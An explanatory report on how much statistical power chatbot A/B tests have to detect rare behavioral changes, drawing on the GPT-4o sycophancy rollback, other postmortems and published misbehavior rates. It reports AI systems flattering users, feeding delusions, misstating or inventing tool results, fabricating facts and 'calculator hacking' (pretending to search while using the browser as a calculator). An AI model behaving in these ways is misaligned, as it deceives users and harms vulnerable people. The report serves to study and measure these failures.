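# Statistical Power of A/B Tests to Detect Rare Behavioral Shifts in Chatbots

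## A/B tests, behavior rates and statistical power

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to the current or a new version of a product and compares outcomes. Companies that run chatbots often test a new model, or new standing instructions for an existing model, this way before releasing it to everyone. They mostly want to know whether people like the new version and keep using it, but it may also behave differently, for example by flattering users more or going along more readily with their delusions. Whether an A/B test can detect such a change depends on its power, the probability that it detects a change of a given size if the change is real. A test that is adequate for measuring popularity can have very little power to detect a change in a behavior that appears in one reply out of twenty thousand.

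### How a chatbot A/B test runs

Online A/B tests grew out of the same statistics as randomized trials in medicine. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that a single experiment at Bing, Google or LinkedIn commonly reaches over a million users, and that measurement usually takes a week or a few weeks. One group of users, the control arm, keeps the current version while another, the treatment arm, gets the new one. Users are assigned at random, so both arms have roughly the same proportions of students, programmers and people in distress. If outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause.

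*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved and A/B tested the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each update, Meta randomly assigned eligible users to a test arm or a control arm, typically with 10% of traffic in each, and compared the arms over one week. The 10% was a compromise between speed, risk and statistical power. That compromise is awkward when the concern is harm, because a larger test arm increases power but also exposes more people to the untested model.

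Meta judged success by two metrics. "Engagement breadth" is the share of periods in the week during which a user engaged at all, averaged over the arm. "Engagement depth" is the total engagement per user among those who engaged at least once. Meta divided the treatment arm's figure by the control arm's and reported the percentage change with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. After the public launch, seven of eight new models raised both metrics, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Because depth leaves out users who never engage, a version that drove casual users away could raise it without anyone chatting more.

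### Satisfaction signals and behavior rates

Chatbot companies typically record aggregate metrics, which are averaged over all users or conversations. In an early example, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) reports A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users of the Chai platform, judged by conversation length and user retention. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. These metrics are convenient because the product logs what users do.

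Chat logs don't record how often a chatbot encourages delusions, so someone has to define encouragement in writing, and a grader (a model or person that labels whether a reply shows a given behavior) has to apply that definition to the replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. Their "mental health" category covers replies in which the model "mirrors, reinforces, or escalates delusional, manic, or paranoid beliefs". The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which used a fixed prompt for each category and labeled only the last reply in each conversation. Williams and colleagues note that their rates are the outputs of these procedures, which may be imperfect.

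A behavior rate depends on both the chatbot and how the behavior is defined. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of the conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A definition that also counted milder agreement or praise would give a higher rate for the same conversations.

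Meta measured engagement and chatbot behavior separately. Engagement came from the A/B tests. For preachy tone, false refusals and violations of a character's instructions, Meta generated replies to curated prompts offline and had a language model grade them. It counted emoji use with a simple rule. Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 of the model. Version 11 was among the most successful in the A/B tests, with engagement depth up 18.2%, while version 12 was the only failure, with depth down 2.9%. Other things changed between those versions too, so the comparison is little evidence of whether users like emojis, but it suggests that one probably couldn't have inferred the emoji rate from the engagement figures.

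A company could run a grader over the replies in both arms of an A/B test to measure the behavior rate for each version. Because assignment is random, comparing the two rates would give about the best evidence possible of a behavioral shift.

The rates that matter most for safety tend to be low. Williams and colleagues graded a sample of GPT-5.4 conversations from March 2026 and found the "mental health" behavior in 5.2 of every 100,000 assistant turns (chatbot replies). At that rate, a hypothetical service that produced 100 million replies a day would produce about 5,000 cases a day (own arithmetic). If a new version doubled the rate, about 5,000 more replies a day would feed a user's delusion, mania or paranoia, while 99.99% of replies would remain free of the problem. Not every labeled reply does serious damage, but a company still has reason to care about a doubling, even if the average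 user wouldn't notice it.

### False alarms, power and the minimum detectable effect

The statistics are easier to follow with a common behavior. Suppose a grader finds flattery in 10% of replies under the current version, close to Anthropic's figure for sycophancy, and the true rate under the new version is 11%. How many replies must the grader label in each arm to detect the difference?

Two arms with identical chatbots would still show slightly different counts by chance, so the analyst needs a threshold, a difference large enough that chance would seldom produce it. The false alarm rate, or significance level, is the probability of concluding that there is a change when there is none. By convention it is usually 5%, and in a two-sided test that 5% covers apparent rises and apparent falls together.

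Analysts often summarize a result by its P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the two versions were the same. If it falls below 5%, they report a significant difference. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against the very common mistake of reading a P value of 0.40 as a 40% chance that the versions are the same. The P value can't be that chance because its calculation assumes they are the same.

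With a two-sided false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,750 independent replies per arm (own arithmetic). The steps behind the figure are short:

- With 14,750 replies in each arm, the grader should find about 1,475 flattering replies under the old version and about 1,620 under the new one.
- Luck typically moves the measured difference between the two rates by about 0.36 percentage points in either direction (the standard error).
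- A 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at roughly twice the standard error, or 0.7 points.
- The true difference is 1 point, so the measured difference clears the threshold in about 80% of such tests. In the other 20% luck pulls it below 0.7, and the test reports no significant change.

Miller (2014), in *The Low Base Rate Problem*, gives 14,313 for the same comparison; the small difference comes from a slightly different variance formula. Both figures hold only if replies are independent. Replies to the same user tend to be similar, so a real test would need a larger sample.

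The same calculation can start from the sample size and give the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest change that a test of that size detects with a stated power, usually 80%. In the flattery example, with 14,750 replies per arm, it is one percentage point. Kohavi and colleagues note that detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% would therefore take close to 58,000 replies per arm (own arithmetic).

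The 80% power target is a convention, and it may be a poor one for safety. A test that meets it exactly will miss one in five real changes of the size it was built to find. That seems tolerable for a small gain in popularity, which the company can look for again next month. For a rise in dangerous advice, a company might well prefer to miss only one in twenty, which in the flattery example would take about 24,400 replies per arm instead of 14,750 (own arithmetic).

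### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Now suppose the company grades only 2,000 replies in each arm. The true rates are still 10% and 11%, but the power drops to about 18% (own arithmetic). Roughly four times out of five, the test will find no significant difference in flattery, and someone in the launch meeting will probably take that to mean flattery did not change. Even if the measured rates were equal, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9 points (own arithmetic), so the data would be compatible with a new version that flatters people in nearly 12% of its replies.

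Medical trials have long had this problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed. If the difference the investigators cared about was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. This is no higher than the usual false positive rate, so the result could hardly help distinguish a worthwhile difference from none. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also cites 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five showed a significant effect, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

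*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that a true effect nearly always exists, and that usually only its direction and size remain to be determined. The argument also applies to chatbots, since two different models are unlikely to flatter people at exactly the same rate. A company needs to know whether the rate rose by enough to matter, and a result of "not significant" can't settle that on its own. A confidence interval for the change can rule out a serious rise if its upper end is below the smallest rise the company would consider serious.

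How people read an inconclusive result also seems to depend on what they hope for. Meta's first A/B tests, before the public launch, were small, and some of their confidence intervals included zero. Nie and colleagues were encouraged that the estimates were all positive, and Meta went ahead with the launch. That is a reasonable way to treat weak evidence of a benefit, but weak evidence of harm is rarely treated the same way, and a small, non-significant rise in bad replies tends to count as a pass. Altman and Bland ask whether an absence of evidence justifies doing nothing about risks to public health, and in a chatbot test with 2,000 replies per arm it does not.

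### Three ways a real change goes unseen

An A/B test can miss a real change in behavior because nobody measured the behavior, the sample was too small, or averaging diluted the change.

Adding users to an A/B test does not help detect a behavior that nobody is measuring. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The A/B tests had looked good, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Doubling the number of test users would have produced a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update, and might even have strengthened the case for release, since OpenAI notes that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies. A company may also fail to measure a behavior because it has never thought of it. GPT-5.1 introduced a habit that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", in which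 the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. Graders had no category for this behavior until someone noticed and described it.

A company can measure the right behavior and still collect too few replies to detect a change in it. A sample of 14,750 replies per arm sufficed for flattery. For a behavior with a base rate (its rate under the current version) of 5 per 100,000 turns, a control arm of that size would contain 0.7 cases on average, and about half of such arms would contain none. If the new version doubled the rate, the treatment arm would contain 1.5 cases on average (own arithmetic). Two identical chatbots would often produce one case and two, or none and one. Williams and colleagues point out that even a million conversations are unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

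Dilution can hide a change that is large for the people it affects. The sycophancy rate in Anthropic's guidance conversations was 9% overall, but 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationship questions made up 12% of the guidance conversations, which in turn made up roughly 6% of all conversations, so they account for about 0.7% of the total. If a new model doubled sycophancy in relationship conversations, from 25% to 50%, and changed nothing else, the rate over all guidance conversations would rise from 9% to 12%. Over all conversations, it would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points (own arithmetic). Splitting the results by topic would make the doubling easier to see, but the sample would be much smaller, since only about 7,000 out of a million conversations would be about relationships.

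## What incident reports show about tests that missed a change

Companies sometimes publish postmortems of bad releases, explaining what went wrong and why their tests missed it. The most detailed one on chatbot behavior covers OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Flattery is common, and the update increased it so much that users noticed within a weekend. The change should have been statistically easy to detect, yet OpenAI saw no sign of trouble in its A/B test.

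### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For such an update, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April changes included fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

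The new model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test.

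*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. One version, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. If people like being flattered, choosing the winner this way favors the most flattering candidate, so the A/B test may have helped select the flattering behavior that it failed to detect.

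Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In its own, milder account, OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off" and that some worried more about tone and style, but that sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing. The difference matters because a company can measure a problem once it has been named, but can easily overrule a vague unease.

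OpenAI launched anyway, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on April 24 and finished on April 25. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, then changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, late on April 27. The next day it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

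OpenAI replaced the update with GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes an earlier complaint by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. If GG was also the control arm in the A/B test, the test compared two flattering models.

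An A/B test measures only the difference between its arms, which makes gradual drift hard to catch. Suppose five successive updates each raise the flattery rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 10% to 12.5%. With 14,750 graded replies per arm, a test of any one update has only a 25–30% chance of detecting the rise. A test of the same size comparing the fifth update with the version before the first would almost certainly detect the total rise (own arithmetic). A company worried about drift would therefore benefit from keeping an old version as a second control.

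### Would a larger A/B test have caught it?

OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" for sycophancy, and the evidence mostly supports this. If so, adding users would not have helped the tests detect it.

Sample size was probably not the constraint. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the rollback, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a test arm with 0.1% of them would have 500,000 users (own arithmetic). OpenAI says only that the test group was small.

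The thumbs ratings, one of the test's metrics, were also a poor check on this model because OpenAI had used such ratings to train it. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on that metric, whether it earns them with better answers or with flattery.

In its first statement, OpenAI instead blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If that is right, the existing metrics might have worked in a longer test, since people may tire of flattery. Later events give this little support. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is weak evidence,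 because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, but it suggests that two months of usage data might not count against the more flattering model.

The average user may well have liked HH, as the A/B test indicated, despite the public backlash. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the users who hated it were the most vocal ones. A company can still have good reason to withdraw a model that the average user likes.

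### What a measured flattery rate might have shown

OpenAI did not publish a flattery rate for HH or GG, so the sample sizes here use assumed rates. If GG flattered users in 10% of replies and HH in 20%, a test would have needed about 200 independent replies per arm for 80% power. A rise from 10% to 12% would have required about 3,800 per arm (own arithmetic). Since people noticed the change within days, the true rise was probably large, and a grader with a sensible definition of flattery could probably have found it in a few hundred replies.

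OpenAI made this kind of measurement a few months later, using random samples of replies from early A/B tests to compare GPT-5's main chat model with the most recent GPT-4o (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). With GPT-5, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less among paying users. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, or by 64% (own arithmetic), which roughly agrees with the live results. The card gives the live results only as relative changes, without a base rate or sample size. If the starting rate was 10%, detecting a 69% fall would also take about 200 replies per arm (own arithmetic).

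Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks the company should have tested for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asks what the tests would have shown, a question related to whether the results would have stopped the launch.

Whether a test catches a change depends largely on how it defines the behavior. OpenAI later described HH as also validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. A grader that checked only for praise would have missed those replies, which are arguably more dangerous than praise.

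Offline scores can also be unstable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its own October API tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 with SpiralBench benchmark results from mid-August. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times, but the results for GPT-5 reversed completely. A company that compared its new model's score with one saved two months earlier could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Grading both arms of a live A/B test avoids this problem because the two versions run at the same time and the same grader labels both.

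Even when the rate of flattery is measured reliably, someone has to decide how much of an increase is too much. Reducing flattery can increase other failures, as *FIGS* (2026) found when it ran eight models on test scenarios under two system prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the sycophancy tests under one prompt and 3.1% under the other, which told it to prioritize accuracy. But with the accuracy prompt, a second kind of failure, which the paper links to paternalism, rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A launch rule based on flattery alone would have favored the accuracy prompt despite that increase.

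Outsiders still often lack the figures they need to tell whether a chatbot's behavior has changed. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), which cites the AI news site Mixed, OpenAI's note had no comparative results on flattery, so readers could not tell whether it had decreased. The accompanying safety document reported more factual errors than the previous version on all six of its measures, and a fall from 51.73 to 48.68 on a mental health benchmark.

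### Expert judgment as a reason to block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. It also said it would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". For some models, it planned an "alpha" phase to let volunteers try them early and give direct feedback.

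A standing commitment to listen to testers is a sensible response to a case in which some of the experts were right and the metrics were misleading. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. He argues that researchers habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that having so many measurements can make what they don't measure seem unimportant. The commitment counteracts that habit.

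Nobody knows how often the testers are wrong. With an A/B test, the company chooses the false alarm rate and can calculate the power. Vibe checks have one famous success, which is little evidence of how often testers object to models that would have been fine. Lambert notes that weird models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report whether the Model Behavior team had also objected to GG. If it hadn't, the same team missed a sycophantic model a month earlier.

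Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate model in 20 has a serious behavioral fault that the metrics miss, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty candidates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 candidates, they would object to 23, of which only four would be faulty. If the company blocked all 23, managers would have some reason to start overruling the testers again. The company could estimate the real rates by recording each verdict before launch and by occasionally giving testers an old version with a known fault, without identifying it.

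An informal check has very little power to detect rare behaviors. Williams and colleagues measured replies that feed delusions or mania at a rate of 5.2 per 100,000. At that rate, a tester would have to read about 13,300 ordinary replies for an even chance of finding one, which would take over two months at 200 replies a day (own arithmetic). Testers can pretend to be in distress, which should make such replies more common, but then they are no longer observing how often the behavior occurs in normal use.

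An objection can be useful without settling the matter by itself. If the Model Behavior team named sycophancy before the launch, as the employees say, OpenAI could have defined it, run a grader over replies from both arms and compared how often it appeared before deciding. This seems to be the best use of expert judgment here, since people are good at noticing that something is odd and a graded sample can then establish how common it is.

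### Faults that affect a small share of requests

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's replies for part of its traffic in August and early September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that run the models, and Anthropic had not changed the models.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It began on August 5 and initially affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of users affected was higher than the share of requests because each person sends many requests.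 If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of being affected (own arithmetic). The actual errors were not independent, since a user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it.

The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The third affected a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The failures depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

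Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and early releases to small "canary" groups. The company gives these reasons why they didn't reveal the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark results held up. The evaluations were noisy. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

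The misrouting became much easier for a test to detect when it grew from 0.8% to 16% of requests. Suppose 10% of replies are normally poor, but 20% of misrouted replies are. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of poor replies rises only to 10.08%, and a test would need about 2.2 million graded replies per arm to detect the increase. At 16%, the overall rate rises to 11.6%, and about 5,900 replies per arm are enough (own arithmetic). No A/B test in early August could have measured the later, larger effect, because the server change that caused it hadn't happened yet. And if both arms of a test had used the faulty routing, the bug would have degraded both and largely canceled out of the comparison.

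### Later cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2025, programmers complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had become worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) writes that his team at first found no evidence of this in its own use or in the main product metrics. A week of full-time investigation turned up several small problems but no single large one. One bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also analyzed how hourly user retention varied with the model, the hardware and other variables, and the results gave some support to separate tests in which older hardware performed slightly worse. A metric that shows no change overall can therefore still be useful when split by the right variable.

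Anthropic traced another episode, in March and April 2026, to three changes in Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one as an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The original testing had been long enough but had not included that evaluation. Another change introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

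The third change was deliberate. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because its tests showed much shorter waits with only slightly worse results. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it. The tests had detected the drop in quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the oddest case, in which the company's models developed a harmless habit of filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. No evaluation or training metric had flagged the habit. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and when staff investigated its verbal tics, a researcher who had noticed the creatures asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. Counting a word takes no grader and hardly any money, so the habit went undetected only because nobody had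 thought to check for it. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other replies (own arithmetic).

### What case reports cannot show

Complaints from users or staff helped reveal the problem in each of these cases, so the published cases are skewed toward faults that people recognize and dislike. Harmful behavior doesn't always produce complaints. In March 2025, before the HH release, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong, but a count of satisfied users would have included the senders.

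Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases establish that the danger is real, but they can't show whether HH was worse than GG in this respect, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people used each version in a comparable state.

Companies rarely write postmortems about successful tests. If OpenAI or Anthropic dropped ten bad candidates after an A/B test, the public would probably hear nothing about them, so readers can't use these reports to estimate how often such tests fail. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the tests' power either, because the reports omit sample sizes and base rates. OpenAI doesn't say how many people tried HH, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of its canary groups.

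## How often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use

The sample size an A/B test needs depends heavily on the base rate of the behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some base rates from large samples of real conversations. Most kinds of harmful reply occur roughly between a few and a hundred times per 100,000, while flattery and factual errors are common enough to express in percentages. Figures that look similar often can't be compared because they measure different things in different units.

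### Rates for ChatGPT

The largest set of rates comes from Williams and colleagues, who analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Each conversation supplies one assistant turn, the last reply. For two of the versions, the rates per 100,000 assistant turns include:

| Behavior | What the grader counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
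|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | Praise, propaganda or help for extremist causes | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Mental health | Feeding delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependency or exclusivity | 12.6 | 32.1 |
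| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Hate | Abuse of protected classes | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | Other abusive or threatening content | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 322.3 |

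For GPT-5.4, these rates range from one reply in 27,000 for self-harm to one in 310 for fabricated facts (own arithmetic). The "fabricated facts" category excludes honest mistakes, which are much more common. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major factual error in 4.8% of replies from GPT-5's thinking model and 11.6% of replies from its faster main model.

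Even in samples this large, the lowest rates rest on few cases. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 in 700,000 turns is about 26 replies, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 5.4. The GPT-5.2 self-harm rate rests on about 10 replies, so the apparent fall from 5.1 to 3.7 could easily be chance, as could the rise in the mental health category. The rise in emotional reliance, however, from about 25 cases in 200,000 turns to about 225 in 700,000, is far larger than chance would produce (own arithmetic). In a smaller sample of 100,000 conversations, a behavior needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing even once (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

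The changes between versions follow no steady trend. Hateful replies went from 11.4 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 38.0 under GPT-5.1, 17.8 under GPT-5.2 and 39.0 under GPT-5.4. Over the same four versions, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 15.9. Williams and colleagues list 27 such changes between successive versions, in nine categories of disallowed content. In 13 of them the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in eight it at least doubled or halved (own count). Some of these changes are based on a handful of cases, but a doubling is a realistic size of change to test for.

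### Which conversations the rates cover

Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. Someone with a painful or embarrassing problem might well choose a Temporary Chat, so the rates for sensitive behaviors could differ across ChatGPT as a whole.

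The rates also cover only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said that the faster main model answers most questions. The two models differ in how often they make factual errors, so a rate for one may not apply to the other. The GPT-5 grader also makes occasional mistakes, which can greatly distort the measured rate when the true rate is 4 in 100,000.

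Outsiders can do little to check these rates because they don't have the conversations. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three research groups study about 250,000 conversations each, using a tool that has Claude answer a question about every conversation and shows researchers only the totals. The company found that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The groups practiced on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude. A published rate therefore depends partly on how the question was worded, and the company had more chance to refine the wording than any outsider.

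### The user's condition and the chatbot's fault

If a person in a manic episode writes to a chatbot and gets a careful, sensible answer, the message is a sign of the user's condition, but the chatbot has not misbehaved.

The best-known figures on this subject describe users rather than chatbot replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it estimates 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people (own arithmetic), including those to whom ChatGPT responded properly. For replies, OpenAI published only relative changes, such as an estimated 65% fall in mental health replies that did not fully meet its guidelines.

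OpenAI's estimate of troubled messages can't be combined with the fault rate from Williams and colleagues to conclude that ChatGPT mishandles half of those messages. OpenAI's estimate, from October 2025, is that 0.01% of messages, or 10 per 100,000, show signs of a mental health emergency. Williams and colleagues found 5.2 faulty mental health replies per 100,000, but that rate comes from a Thinking model in March 2026 and would include a reply that encouraged an isolated delusion. OpenAI also warns that with behavior this rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

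If the definitions did match, the fault rate would be the share of messages that present the problem multiplied by the share of those that the chatbot mishandles. Suppose 10 messages per 100,000 come from people with delusions and the chatbot mishandles 20% of those messages. The fault rate is then 2 per 100,000. If twice as many people with delusions start using the service, the rate rises to 4 per 100,000, even though the chatbot still mishandles 20% of their messages (own arithmetic).

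### Flattery and distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

The clearest absolute rate for flattery comes from Anthropic's study of personal guidance, in which 9% of guidance conversations were sycophantic. Anthropic filtered a million conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left about 639,000, of which some 38,000 sought guidance. Sycophantic guidance therefore appeared in about 530 of every 100,000 conversations (own arithmetic). The rate of flattery in all of Claude's conversations must be higher, because Anthropic did not grade the other 94% for it, and people who show Claude a poem or a business plan can be flattered too.

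Users' behavior also affects this rate. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations in which people pushed back, and in 9% of the others. If users became more argumentative, measured sycophancy would probably rise even if the model didn't change.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information, appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. Anthropic's summary of the research puts the severe rates at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

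The rate depends heavily on whether only severe cases are counted. About 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential to distort beliefs, for example because the chatbot validated a questionable belief. Counting moderate and severe cases together raises the rate from 76 to about 485 per 100,000 conversations (own calculation).

These categories also reflect the user's behavior as well as the chatbot's. Severe distortion of value judgments means the user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude, and severe distortion of actions means the user hands over many decisions. A better model could discourage this, but it can't control what people ask for. Sharma and colleagues measured vulnerability separately and found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, whether or not Claude handled them well.

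Besides potential harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They found such signs in 48 of every 100,000 conversations. They consider this probably a lower bound, since people can act on bad advice without returning to mention it.

### Rates per user, per conversation and per message

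OpenAI's figures for signs of psychosis or mania are 0.07% of users in a week and 0.01% of messages. The first figure is seven times the second because a user counts if just one of their messages that week shows signs. If 10,000 people each sent 50 messages in a week, seven people and 50 messages would show signs, or about seven messages from each of those people (own arithmetic). OpenAI rounded both figures heavily, so this is only a rough estimate of how concentrated the messages are among users.

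OpenAI reports that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The difference between these figures doesn't show the effect of counting messages instead of users, because the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

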